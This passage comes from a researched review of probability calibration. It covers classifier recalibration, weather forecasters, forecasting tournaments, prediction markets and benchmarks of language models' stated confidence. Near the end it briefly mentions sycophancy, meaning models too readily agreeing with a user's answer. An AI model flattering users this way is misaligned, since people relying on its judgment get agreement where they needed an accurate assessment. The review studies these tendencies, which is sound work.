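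If the model's 70% answers are really right 75% of the time, the correction makes their stated confidence less accurate. Isotonic regression can handle such cases because it can fit any non-decreasing map, but it needs more data and can easily fit noise.

Platt and temperature scaling can both produce a continuous range of probabilities, which makes it hard to check whether they have worked. Kumar and colleagues therefore fit a smooth curve first, then sort its outputs into bins with equal numbers of outputs and replace each output with its bin's average. The corrected model produces only a limited set of values, so its calibration can be measured.

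### From overconfident to underconfident classifiers

Temperature scaling became popular after Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, reported that image classifiers had become more accurate but badly overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, a network with 110 layers had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for a much older and smaller network. They argued that a large network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can keep reducing its training loss by becoming more confident.

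Temperature scaling reduced the large network's ECE to 1.3%, compared with 5.0% for isotonic regression. A more flexible method, with thousands of parameters, fitted the noise in the 5,000 correction images and raised the ECE to 25.5%. With 10,000 test images and 15 bins, chance alone would have produced an ECE of about 1.2% if the confidences had been evenly spread, so much of the remaining 1.3% may be noise.

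Newer image classifiers, by contrast, are often underconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three recent networks with three older ones on ImageNet, a large collection of web images, and found that the recent networks were more accurate but underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021 respectively. Larger or more accurate networks therefore need not be overconfident, and a single temperature can correct much of the error in either direction.

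Recalibration doesn't always help, even on similar data. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) tested 21 kinds of classifier on tabular data. Platt scaling improved the logarithmic score in only about half of cases, and isotonic regression made it slightly worse on average. Some of the strongest models rarely benefited. Setting aside data for recalibration left less for training, which may explain part of the loss.

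### When the data change

Recalibration relies on new cases being similar to the ones used for fitting. In the worked example, the correction changes 95% to 80% because 80% of the answers given with 95% confidence were right. If the questions get harder and only 60% of those answers are right, the corrected forecasts are still 20 points too high. If the questions get easier and 97% are right, the original forecasts are off by two points and the corrected ones by 17.

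Hekler and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested classifiers on images with increasing amounts of blur, noise and other damage. The recent networks were underconfident, so their ECE at first fell as the damage lowered their accuracy towards their confidence. Temperature scaling had corrected this underconfidence in one of them, EVA, but it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two most severe levels of damage.

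An underconfident model can look robust to image damage by accident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) argues that such models aren't better calibrated in general, because their underconfidence suits only a certain amount of damage. After temperature scaling on normal images, every model in that comparison had a higher calibration error on damaged images than on normal ones.

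The direct way to keep a model calibrated when its setting changes is to recalibrate it with outcomes from the new setting. Kumar and colleagues point out that this takes relatively few examples, because simple methods fit only one or two numbers. They left open how to keep a model calibrated without any new outcomes.

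## The records of human forecasters and markets

People who state probabilities for a living can be very well calibrated, while people answering quiz questions in a laboratory are usually overconfident. Forecasters in tournaments and traders in betting markets mostly fall between these two groups.

### Weather forecasters

In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, reported on 1,951 weather predictions, each with a weight for how sure he was. He was right on 98.5% of those he rated "almost certain", 93.8% of those he gave a normal weight and 78.7% of those he rated "doubtful". The weights sorted his predictions well, but we can't tell whether he was calibrated because he never said what percentage each weight stood for. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) collects this record and later ones.

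Early percentage forecasts of rain or snow were often too high. In 1951 eight forecasters in Salt Lake City made 1,095 of them, and most of their numbers exceeded the observed frequencies. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspect the forecasters were hedging, since people complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet without one. A later set of 7,188 forecasts from Seattle and Great Falls, Montana, also tended to be too high.

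The US Weather Bureau did much better in its daily forecasts between April 1967 and March 1968. Lichtenstein and colleagues plot a quarter of these forecasts, more than 16,800 for each of three periods ahead. The average gap between forecast probability and observed frequency was three percentage points for the nearest period and five for the furthest. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from operational and experimental programmes that forecasters can give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature.

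Even a good record depends on what counts as rain. In Hartford, Connecticut, it was unclear whether forecasters meant to count a "trace" (less than a hundredth of an inch) as rain. Their six-hour forecasts were well calibrated if traces counted and too high if they didn't. Their twelve-hour forecasts were well calibrated if traces didn't count and too low if they did.

### Quizzes in the laboratory

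In a typical quiz, people choose between two answers, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur, and give a probability from 50% to 100% that they are right. In 1973 forty members of the US armed forces answered 50 such questions and were substantially overconfident. Employees of a research institute and British undergraduates later produced very similar results. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) cites a review from 2000 in which average confidence exceeded accuracy by nine percentage points.

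Overconfidence is worst on hard questions and can turn into underconfidence on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. In a 1962 study by Stuart Oskamp, 28 undergraduates, 23 trainee psychologists and 21 experienced ones read 200 personality-test profiles of male hospital patients and judged whether each was there for psychiatric or medical reasons. All three groups were overconfident overall. The undergraduates were right on 70% of the profiles in their first session, with an average confidence of 78%. But the groups' confidence changed too little with the difficulty of the profiles, so they were underconfident on the easy ones, where they were right 87% of the time with an average confidence of 83%.

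By 1981, Lichtenstein and her co-authors had concluded from such studies that overconfidence increases with the difficulty of the task. Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023) reprints their summary.

People do even worse when they give ranges for unknown quantities. Experimenters asked people for a range with a 1% chance that the true value lay below it and a 1% chance that it lay above. The true value should fall outside such a range 2% of the time, but in most studies it fell outside 20% to 50% of the time.

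### Three explanations

Weather forecasters learn within a day or so whether it rained, and they make the same kind of forecast repeatedly. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, explain that a coherent forecaster who knows all the earlier outcomes always expects to be calibrated, as in Dawid's theorem. Without that feedback, a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if they are independent. For example, a forecaster might give a party a 60% chance in each of 50 districts that will all swing together. The party will then win nearly all of them or nearly none, and neither result would show that 60% was unreasonable. A coherent forecaster can therefore have a bad record on related events, but this hardly accounts for the overconfidence in quizzes about dozens of unrelated facts.

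The direct evidence that feedback improves calibration is weaker than it looks. Murphy thought the Weather Bureau's forecasters had improved through years of experience with probabilities. But he also noted that some of the earlier, worse records came from experiments or from events that forecasters didn't usually give probabilities for, so experience was not the only difference between the earlier and later records.

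Another explanation for overconfidence is the experimenters' choice of questions. Many people would guess that potatoes come from Ireland and not Bolivia, because Ireland is famous for them. Guessing this way may work well in daily life, but it makes people look overconfident on a quiz full of questions where it fails. Some studies find less overconfidence when the questions resemble what people meet every day. But the choice of questions can't fully explain the overconfidence about Oskamp's profiles, because they came from real patients.

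Random noise in judgments can also produce the hard-easy effect. Suppose someone has a 70% chance of being right on each of 300 questions but, depending on mood, writes down 60% for a third of them, 70% for a third and 80% for a third. They will be right on about 70% of each group, so they will look underconfident at 60% and overconfident at 80%. The ends of the scale make this worse. Someone who is guessing should say 50%, which is the lowest value on the scale, so any error makes their stated confidence too high. If they certainly know the answer, they should say 100%, and any error makes it too low. Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu argued in 1994 that noise can produce overconfidence and underconfidence at the same time. But Budescu and Wallsten later maintained, as did others, that noise does not explain all of the overconfidence.

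### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a tournament in which five university groups forecast world events. One group, the Good Judgment Project, was so much more accurate that IARPA stopped funding the other four after two years. Its volunteers answered questions such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by a certain date, and could update their probabilities until the question closed.

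Moore and colleagues analysed three years of this tournament, with 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions. They defined a forecaster's confidence as the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome they thought most likely. Average confidence was 65.4%, and the favoured outcome happened 63.3% of the time, a gap of about two points. Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political experts found a gap of 12 points, and more than 20 for long-range forecasts in the experts' own fields.

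The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive an hour of training or none. The training taught people to guard against overconfidence and to ask how often similar events had happened.

| Condition | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
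| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training mainly lowered confidence, and teamwork mainly raised accuracy. Forecasters were randomly assigned to conditions, so this is good evidence that both helped. The gap between confidence and accuracy varied widely among individual forecasters, with a standard deviation of 7 to 13 points depending on the condition. Much of this variation may be luck, because the average forecaster answered 65 questions, and chance alone would give a standard deviation of about six points on that many.

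The forecasters' worst fault was false certainty. In 7.8% of forecasts they gave an outcome a probability of 100%, but those outcomes happened only 84% of the time. Outcomes they gave a probability of 95% happened more often, 90% of the time. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues found that forecasts of 100% were right about 70% of the time when made in the first fifth of the time a question was open, and about 90% of the time when made in the last fifth. They attribute this to a failure to update.

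Forecasters in their third year were not measurably better calibrated than those in their first, even though all of them saw their scores regularly. Their opinion of their own expertise on a question was also a poor guide to their accuracy or calibration. If years of feedback made weather forecasters so well calibrated, these forecasters should have improved too, unless their feedback was too slow or their questions too varied.

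### Superforecasters

After the first year, the project put the 60 most accurate forecasters, the top 2%, into five elite teams and called them superforecasters. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed highly accurate two years in a row. Their scores didn't fall back towards the average in the second year, which they should have done if the forecasters had reached the top by luck.

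Mellers and colleagues measured calibration and resolution separately. Superforecasters did better on both than trained people in ordinary teams, and their better resolution accounted for a large part of their accuracy. The table gives average Brier scores from the second year for questions open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues use Brier's original scale from 0 to 2, so the scores in the table are half of theirs.

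| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Ordinary team, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Superforecasters were slightly more accurate in a question's first week than untrained individuals were in its last week. Calibration can't explain a lead this large, because the outcomes each group favoured happened nearly as often as the group predicted. Superforecasters could tell much earlier which outcome to favour.

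It is harder to say what made the elite forecasters better, because the project chose them for their scores instead of assigning people to elite teams at random. They also worked harder, making 7.8 predictions per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams.

Good forecasters can still do badly on a single question. In 2011, forecasters estimated the chance that government forces would be involved in a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual frequency of such events over four months, and lowered their estimates as time passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams' average Brier score on that question was 0.72, compared with 0.66 for untrained individuals.

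### Which questions people answered

IARPA chose questions that it thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance of a yes answer. The tournament therefore provides little evidence of how well people judge rare events, such as a coup with a 1% chance. The half-million forecasts also covered only 344 questions, so one surprising outcome could count against more than a thousand forecasts.

Forecasters could also skip questions. Anyone who skipped one received the median score of the others in their group, so answering was worthwhile only if they expected to beat that median. Suppose a forecaster says 90% on 50 questions and is right on 45, but skips 50 others on which they would also have said 90% and been right on only 30. Their record looks perfectly calibrated, but they would have been right on only 75% of all 100 questions. Moore and colleagues left the scores for skipped questions out of their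 analysis, so their results describe calibration on the questions forecasters chose to answer.

### Why a price need not be a probability

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay \$1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The price only balances the money on the two sides. It need not equal the traders' average belief, as the economist Charles Manski showed in a 2006 paper cited in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026). News reports often say that an event has a 62% chance if its contract costs 62 cents.

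For example, suppose 70 traders think an event has a 75% chance, 30 think it has a 5% chance, and each has \$100 to bet. At a price of 70 cents, the optimists spend \$7,000 on 10,000 contracts, and the pessimists spend \$3,000 to take the other side of those contracts at 30 cents each. The market balances at 70 cents, but the traders' average belief is 54%. That average could also be wrong, so we can only find out whether prices work as probabilities by comparing them with outcomes.

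Le did this for 429,000 contracts on two exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. For each kind of contract, Le estimated the number by which the log-odds of the price should be multiplied to match the outcomes, as Platt scaling does. A slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, and one below 1 means that they are too extreme. These are some of the slopes for Kalshi:

| Subject | Last hour | 12–24 hours ahead | 2–7 days ahead | Over a month ahead |
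|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |

By the slope alone, a 70-cent political contract two to seven days before it closes means a chance of about 83%, and a 70-cent weather contract in its last hour means about 64%. (Le's full correction also allows for prices that are too high or too low across the board.)

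A slope above 1 means that favourites are priced too low and longshots too high, a pattern called the favourite-longshot bias, which researchers first studied at racetracks. With a slope of 1.73, a 10-cent contract has only about a 2% chance of paying out, and a 90-cent contract about 98%. The bias tends to be larger when the outcome is further away in time. Economists have proposed several causes, including a taste for risk, misjudged probabilities and the rules of the market, but Le's data don't show which is right.

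Political markets were by far the worst calibrated, with an ECE of 0.117, compared with 0.008 for sports. But they were also the most accurate, with a Brier score of 0.119 against 0.185 for sports. Their resolution was more than twice as high, which far outweighed their poor calibration.

These patterns are less certain than a sample of 353 million trades would normally make them, because all the trades on one event share its outcome. Kalshi's political trades covered only about 850 events. When Le accounted for the shared outcomes, the standard errors of the slopes became about 50 times as large, and roughly half of the variation among the slopes looked like noise. The political pattern remained, and it also appeared on Polymarket, with an average slope of 1.45. Large political trades on Kalshi took place at more compressed prices than small ones, although in theory big traders should know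 more. This finding is weaker, because the same pattern on Polymarket could be due to chance.

### Betting on other people's goals

On Manifold, a site where people trade with play money, users often open markets about themselves, such as "Will I finish my thesis draft by Friday?" *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared 6,150 of these markets with 6,272 about outside events. Psychologists have found that people are too optimistic about their own plans and that onlookers are less so, which suggests that a market of onlookers should predict these outcomes well.

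The average final price in the personal markets was 49.4%, but only 45.0% of them resolved yes, a gap of 4.4 points. For the outside events the gap was 0.9 points. Among markets with final prices between 20% and 80%, the gap was 9.4 points for personal markets and 1.2 points for outside events. Part of the difference came from the kinds of markets involved. When Chen and colleagues compared markets of similar size, length and price, the extra optimism in personal markets fell to 2.2 points. It was 1.9 points when they compared markets by the same users.

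Almost all the markets opened at 50%. On the first day, onlookers lowered the prices for outside events, which happen less than half of the time, by an average of 4.5 points. They lowered the prices for people's goals by only 0.8 points, although people also achieved those less than half of the time. This optimism about goals appeared even in markets where the person with the goal never traded.

Wishful thinking is one possible reason. Onlookers lowered the prices of markets about things the person wouldn't want, such as falling ill, and those markets were not overpriced. Onlookers who had dealt with the person before were no better than strangers at picking the winning side. Chen and colleagues treat both results as exploratory.

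Prices for outside events were not calibrated at every level, even though their average gap was small. Their slope was 1.32, so they were compressed towards 50% like Kalshi's political prices. High prices were too low and low prices were too high, and these errors mostly cancel in the average. The personal markets had a Brier score of 0.105, compared with 0.049 for outside events, mainly because their prices separated successes from failures less well. This was a bigger problem than optimism, so a correction that Chen and colleagues fitted to older markets improved forecasts in newer ones by only 1.5%. Much of the missing information came late, from the person whose goal it was. That person's trades supplied 38% of the price movement towards the right answer, compared with 9% for people who opened markets about outside events.

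### Can people learn to be calibrated?

Some early training experiments improved calibration. In 1958 Joe and Pauline Adams asked 14 people to judge whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and showed them their own calibration curves after each of five sessions. Their average calibration error fell by 48%, but it rose by 36% among six people who saw only a count of their answers. In a later experiment, people who received calibration feedback while practising on coloured dots, general statements and weights were better calibrated on word pairs than people who had practised without it.

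Oskamp improved his undergraduates' calibration with two kinds of training. He taught one group four simple rules for reading the profiles, which raised their diagnostic accuracy from 67% to 73% and left their confidence at 78%. He gave the other group feedback on their calibration, which lowered their confidence from 78% to 74% and left their accuracy at 68%.

Calibration training doesn't always carry over to other tasks. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found modest improvement on several related tasks and none on two others. About a third of their subjects were already well calibrated on some tasks before training. Kadane and Lichtenstein suggested that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced, since a reasonable person without feedback need not expect to be calibrated. The Good Judgment Project's results are more encouraging, because the benefits of its training lasted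 the whole forecasting year on a wide range of questions. However, its forecasters also received regular scores, which may have helped maintain those benefits.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tested whether people can learn calibration by seeing a computer program's predictions. In the study, 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed "blasts", immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 images and saw the right answer after each. Then they practised with the predictions of an image classifier that was right 94% of the time, and finally judged new images without help. During practice, one group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw a recalibrated version, which was usually close to certain, and a third saw only "blast" or "not blast".

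Only the group that saw the cautious, miscalibrated probabilities became better calibrated. Its average calibration score fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other two groups stayed at about 0.065. Its resolution rose slightly, but not clearly more than the other groups' did, and all three groups became about three percentage points more accurate. So the group seems mostly to have learned to give less extreme answers in general, rather than to recognize which cells were difficult.

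Adding up the parts of the Brier score shows that the novices improved from about 0.255 before they saw the classifier to about 0.225 afterwards. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, slightly better than they did at first. They could already tell the cells apart to some extent, but their overconfidence had cancelled the benefit.

The recalibrated probabilities suited a program with 94% accuracy, but novices were right about 70% of the time, so a novice who copied that level of certainty would have been badly overconfident. The final test used more images of the same kind, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would also become more cautious about other subjects.

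## Tests of language models' confidence in their answers

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence from the probabilities it computes while writing, the agreement among its repeated answers, the confidence it states as a number, or behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. These measures often give different results, and a model can be calibrated on one and badly miscalibrated on another.

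### Four ways to read a model's confidence

Suppose someone asks a model "What is the capital of France?" The model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the probability that the whole reply is "Paris" is 55%, then 55% is that answer's token probability. Most of the other 45% may belong to longer replies that give the same answer, such as "The capital of France is Paris," so it doesn't necessarily reflect doubt about the capital.

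The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of the tokens' probabilities, so two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 40% give 36%. This would make long answers look doubtful, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is 60% here. Only people who run the model themselves, or whose provider reveals its probabilities, can calculate either number.

A tester can measure semantic confidence using only the text of a model's replies. The tester asks the same question 20 times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and groups the replies by meaning. If 11 replies are "Paris", eight are "The capital of France is Paris" and one is "Lyon", the semantic confidence in Paris is 19/20, or 95%. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes a related measure, semantic entropy, which reflects how the replies are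 spread over all the meanings. Both measures require many replies per question and a way to judge which replies mean the same thing, usually with another model.

Verbalized confidence is the number a model writes when asked how sure it is, as in "Paris, 99%". Any model that can follow the instruction can give this number in a single reply.

A model may answer "Paris" flatly, write "I think it's Paris, but please check", or decline to answer. Anyone can observe this behaviour, but it doesn't come with a number, so testers usually just count how often it happens. Developers can also train a model to signal uncertainty. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained one to write a marker in the middle of its reasoning when a step seemed unreliable, so that another program could look up the missing fact before the model answered.

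Token probability measures how likely a model is to produce one exact wording. Semantic confidence measures how consistently the model gives answers with the same meaning, so a model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia every time has 100% semantic confidence in a wrong answer. Verbalized confidence is also text that the model generates, and it may partly copy how people write about being sure.

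In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and co-authors asked a model whether its own proposed answer was true and measured the probability it assigned to the word "True". This well-known method is now called P(True). According to *Not One Belief* (2026), they found it fairly well calibrated for large models on many single questions. In longer conversations, *Not One Belief* found that P(True) still ranked right answers above wrong ones. It hardly changed when a user repeated the question or agreed, and changed mainly when someone contradicted the answer. Verbalized confidence changed mostly in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, where it followed the length of the conversation instead of the evidence.

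Calibration can also depend on the language of the question. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* tested seven models on multiple-choice questions in African languages and in English. In English, verbalized confidence and token probability were about equally well calibrated. In the African languages, both were poorly calibrated, but verbalized confidence was worse, with an ECE of 0.561 compared with 0.429 for token probability. The prompts for the two measures led to the same choice on only 73% of the African-language questions, but the difference remained on those questions alone.

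### The prompt can decide which measure looks better

An answer's token probability depends on the text before it, so researchers can get different results depending on the prompt they use. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested how much this matters with five open models and four sets of questions, which made 20 combinations of 734 to 1,155 questions each. In each combination, they kept the model's answers, its verbalized confidence and the grading fixed, and changed only the prompt before the answer when they read the token probabilities.

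One prompt contained only the question. The other was the original prompt, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct.

| Average over 20 combinations | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Verbalized confidence was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones than token probability measured after the bare question, but worse than token probability measured after the original prompt. For both ECE and AUROC, whether verbalized confidence or token probability did better depended on the prompt in eight of the 20 combinations, counting only changes too large to attribute to chance.

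The average ECE for token probability was almost the same with both prompts, but the errors were in opposite directions. Token probability averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. The average was below the model's accuracy in 18 combinations with the bare question and above it in all 20 with the original prompt.

Most of the difference came from the instruction. A prompt that asked only for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, removed much of it. Perhaps a model given only a question is likely to reply in a full sentence, so a one-word answer has a low probability even when the model would nearly always give that answer. If so, token probability after a question alone partly reflects the model's style of answering.

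### ConfidenceBench

Companies often hide their models' token probabilities, so tests of commercial models tend to use verbalized confidence. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100 for each. They tested each model three times and kept the questions private so that developers could not train on them.

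The test had 50 questions of each of four kinds. The first kind asked the model to picture a physical scene and work out, for example, where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. The second asked for a calculation in which one slip leads to a plausible wrong option. The third asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and the fourth asked for something practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

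Someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence every time has an expected Brier score of $0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.1875$. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. The last column of the table shows what each model would have scored if it had given the same answers but always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence.

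| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.110 | 0.207 |
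| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues rank the models' "calibration" by Brier score, which also rewards accuracy and discrimination. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore ranks above Claude Sonnet 4.5 although its ECE is higher. The two leaders tie, but Gemini gets more of its score from answering correctly, and Claude gets more from giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. Compared with constant confidence, Claude's stated numbers improved its score by 0.079 and Gemini's improved its score by 0.040.

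The guessing baseline can also be misleading. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, but a perfectly calibrated model that was right 67% of the time and always gave 67% as its confidence would too. Claude Opus 4.1 had that accuracy and scored slightly worse than random guessing would, yet its confidence carried information, since constant confidence would have scored 0.220. This explanation doesn't apply to Flash-Lite, whose confidence was nearly always close to 25% or between 80% and 100% and had little relation to whether it was right.

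ECE measures calibration more directly, but with only 200 questions, chance alone can produce an ECE of about 0.07. The lowest ECEs in the table are therefore not evidence of miscalibration, and the differences between them mean little.

On the unknowable questions, the better models usually gave a confidence of 25% but were right more often than that. Perhaps some wrong options were easier to rule out than the question writer had intended. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with standard effort, then worsened to 0.121 with high effort.

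Some models declined to answer, mostly on the questions about words in books and often because of copyright. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time, so its score partly reflects its copyright rules. Claude models and the newer Gemini models almost never refused, and expressed doubt by stating lower confidence.

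The human baseline is a single volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. The two best models beat this person by 0.002, a smaller difference than the variation in their scores between runs. The volunteer's reported scores on the four kinds of question average 66%, but the reported overall score is 70.5%. The result doesn't show how people in general compare with these models.

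### Predicting success on open problems

A newer model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, was badly overconfident on a much harder task. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked it to list 100 unsolved mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave its probability of settling each one on 12 August 2026 and worked on them until 1 September.

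Khaitan and colleagues removed 13 problems, mainly because they had already been solved or their statements were faulty. The model settled nine of the remaining 87, with proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Its average stated probability was 61.7%, which would correspond to about 54 solutions.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
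| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, and always stating the actual success rate of 10.3% would have scored 0.093. The model's overconfidence often came from treating a promising simplification of the problem as a nearly finished proof. In the problem it rated at 90%, for example, it reduced the conjecture to inequalities that it couldn't prove.

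The probabilities still ranked the problems fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with little time would do better to start with the highest-rated problems, while ignoring the probabilities themselves. But with only nine successes, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.10, and some of the solved problems were closely related and had the same argument as their solution. The evidence that the ranking is useful is therefore much weaker than the evidence of overconfidence.

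The way the model chose the problems probably made it look more overconfident. If its estimates are partly noise, keeping only the problems with high estimates will favour those it overrates. It might be less overconfident on a list that somebody else chose.

### Habits in the numbers

Language models mostly state confidence between 80% and 100%, and mostly in multiples of five, according to a finding by Miao Xiong and co-authors cited in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026). A model that never states confidence below 80% can't be calibrated on questions it gets right 40% of the time.

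Models that reason at length before answering also tend to state high confidence. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three small open reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B) on a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and even the wrong answers were mostly given with high confidence.

Xiong and co-authors found that asking a model for several possible answers, each with its own probability, reduced calibration error. Katherine Tian and co-authors found that asking GPT-4 for four candidates instead of one lowered the ECE on the SciQ and TruthfulQA question sets but raised it on TriviaQA.

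### More confidence in its own answers

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models multiple-choice questions, each with a proposed answer that appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. They measured the model's confidence with P(True), a percentage, and a choice of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

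| Measure | Extra confidence in "own" answer | Increase in ECE | Extra confidence, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 0.098 | 7.6 points |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 0.179 | 11.2 points |
| Phrase | 26.8 points | 0.261 | 22.2 points |

The first two columns of figures are averages over the six open models, which differed widely. For percentages, the extra confidence was 35 points in Qwen3 30B but only 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B. The effect also appeared on mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions and questions without listed options. Sycophancy, another known tendency of these models, would have the opposite effect, making them agree more readily with an answer from the user.

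In the main experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four options as the model's "own" answer, so three quarters of these answers were wrong. The experiment therefore shows that a model becomes more confident when the conversation presents an answer as its own, whether or not it would have given that answer. The percentage question was also worded slightly differently, with "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

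Exactly one of the four options is right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total ranged from 198% to 315% across measures when the options were presented as the model's own answers, and from 135% to 243% when they were presented as the user's.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking how likely it is to be right. This remedy needs no access to the model's internals, and it made the models better calibrated. But it may work mainly by lowering confidence in all answers, which helps any overconfident model. It is less clear whether it helps someone pick out the wrong answers, since the extra confidence went to right and wrong answers alike.

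Kim and Kang gave models answers without saying who had written them. The models' verbalized confidence barely differed between right answers and plausible wrong ones from another model, and it was higher for a model's own wrong answers. It also changed depending on how they wrote a correct answer.

### The gap between internal and stated confidence

A model's network may hold better information about its accuracy than the confidence it states. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for this information in three families of small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At each layer, a network represents the text so far as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Miao and Ungar recorded the activations just before a model answered a question, and had it answer each question 50 times to measure how often it was right.

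They then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations that predicts how often the model will be right. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B (the version before post-training), the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy, although nobody had asked the model about its confidence. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state.

Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For these two probes, the cosine was below 0.04 at every layer, so the directions were almost at right angles. Two randomly chosen directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have about the same cosine.

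Weights at right angles don't by themselves show that stated confidence is unrelated to accuracy. Activations tend to rise and fall together, so the two weighted sums can still be correlated. The probe for accuracy may also be detecting features of hard questions rather than the model's assessment of its own answer.

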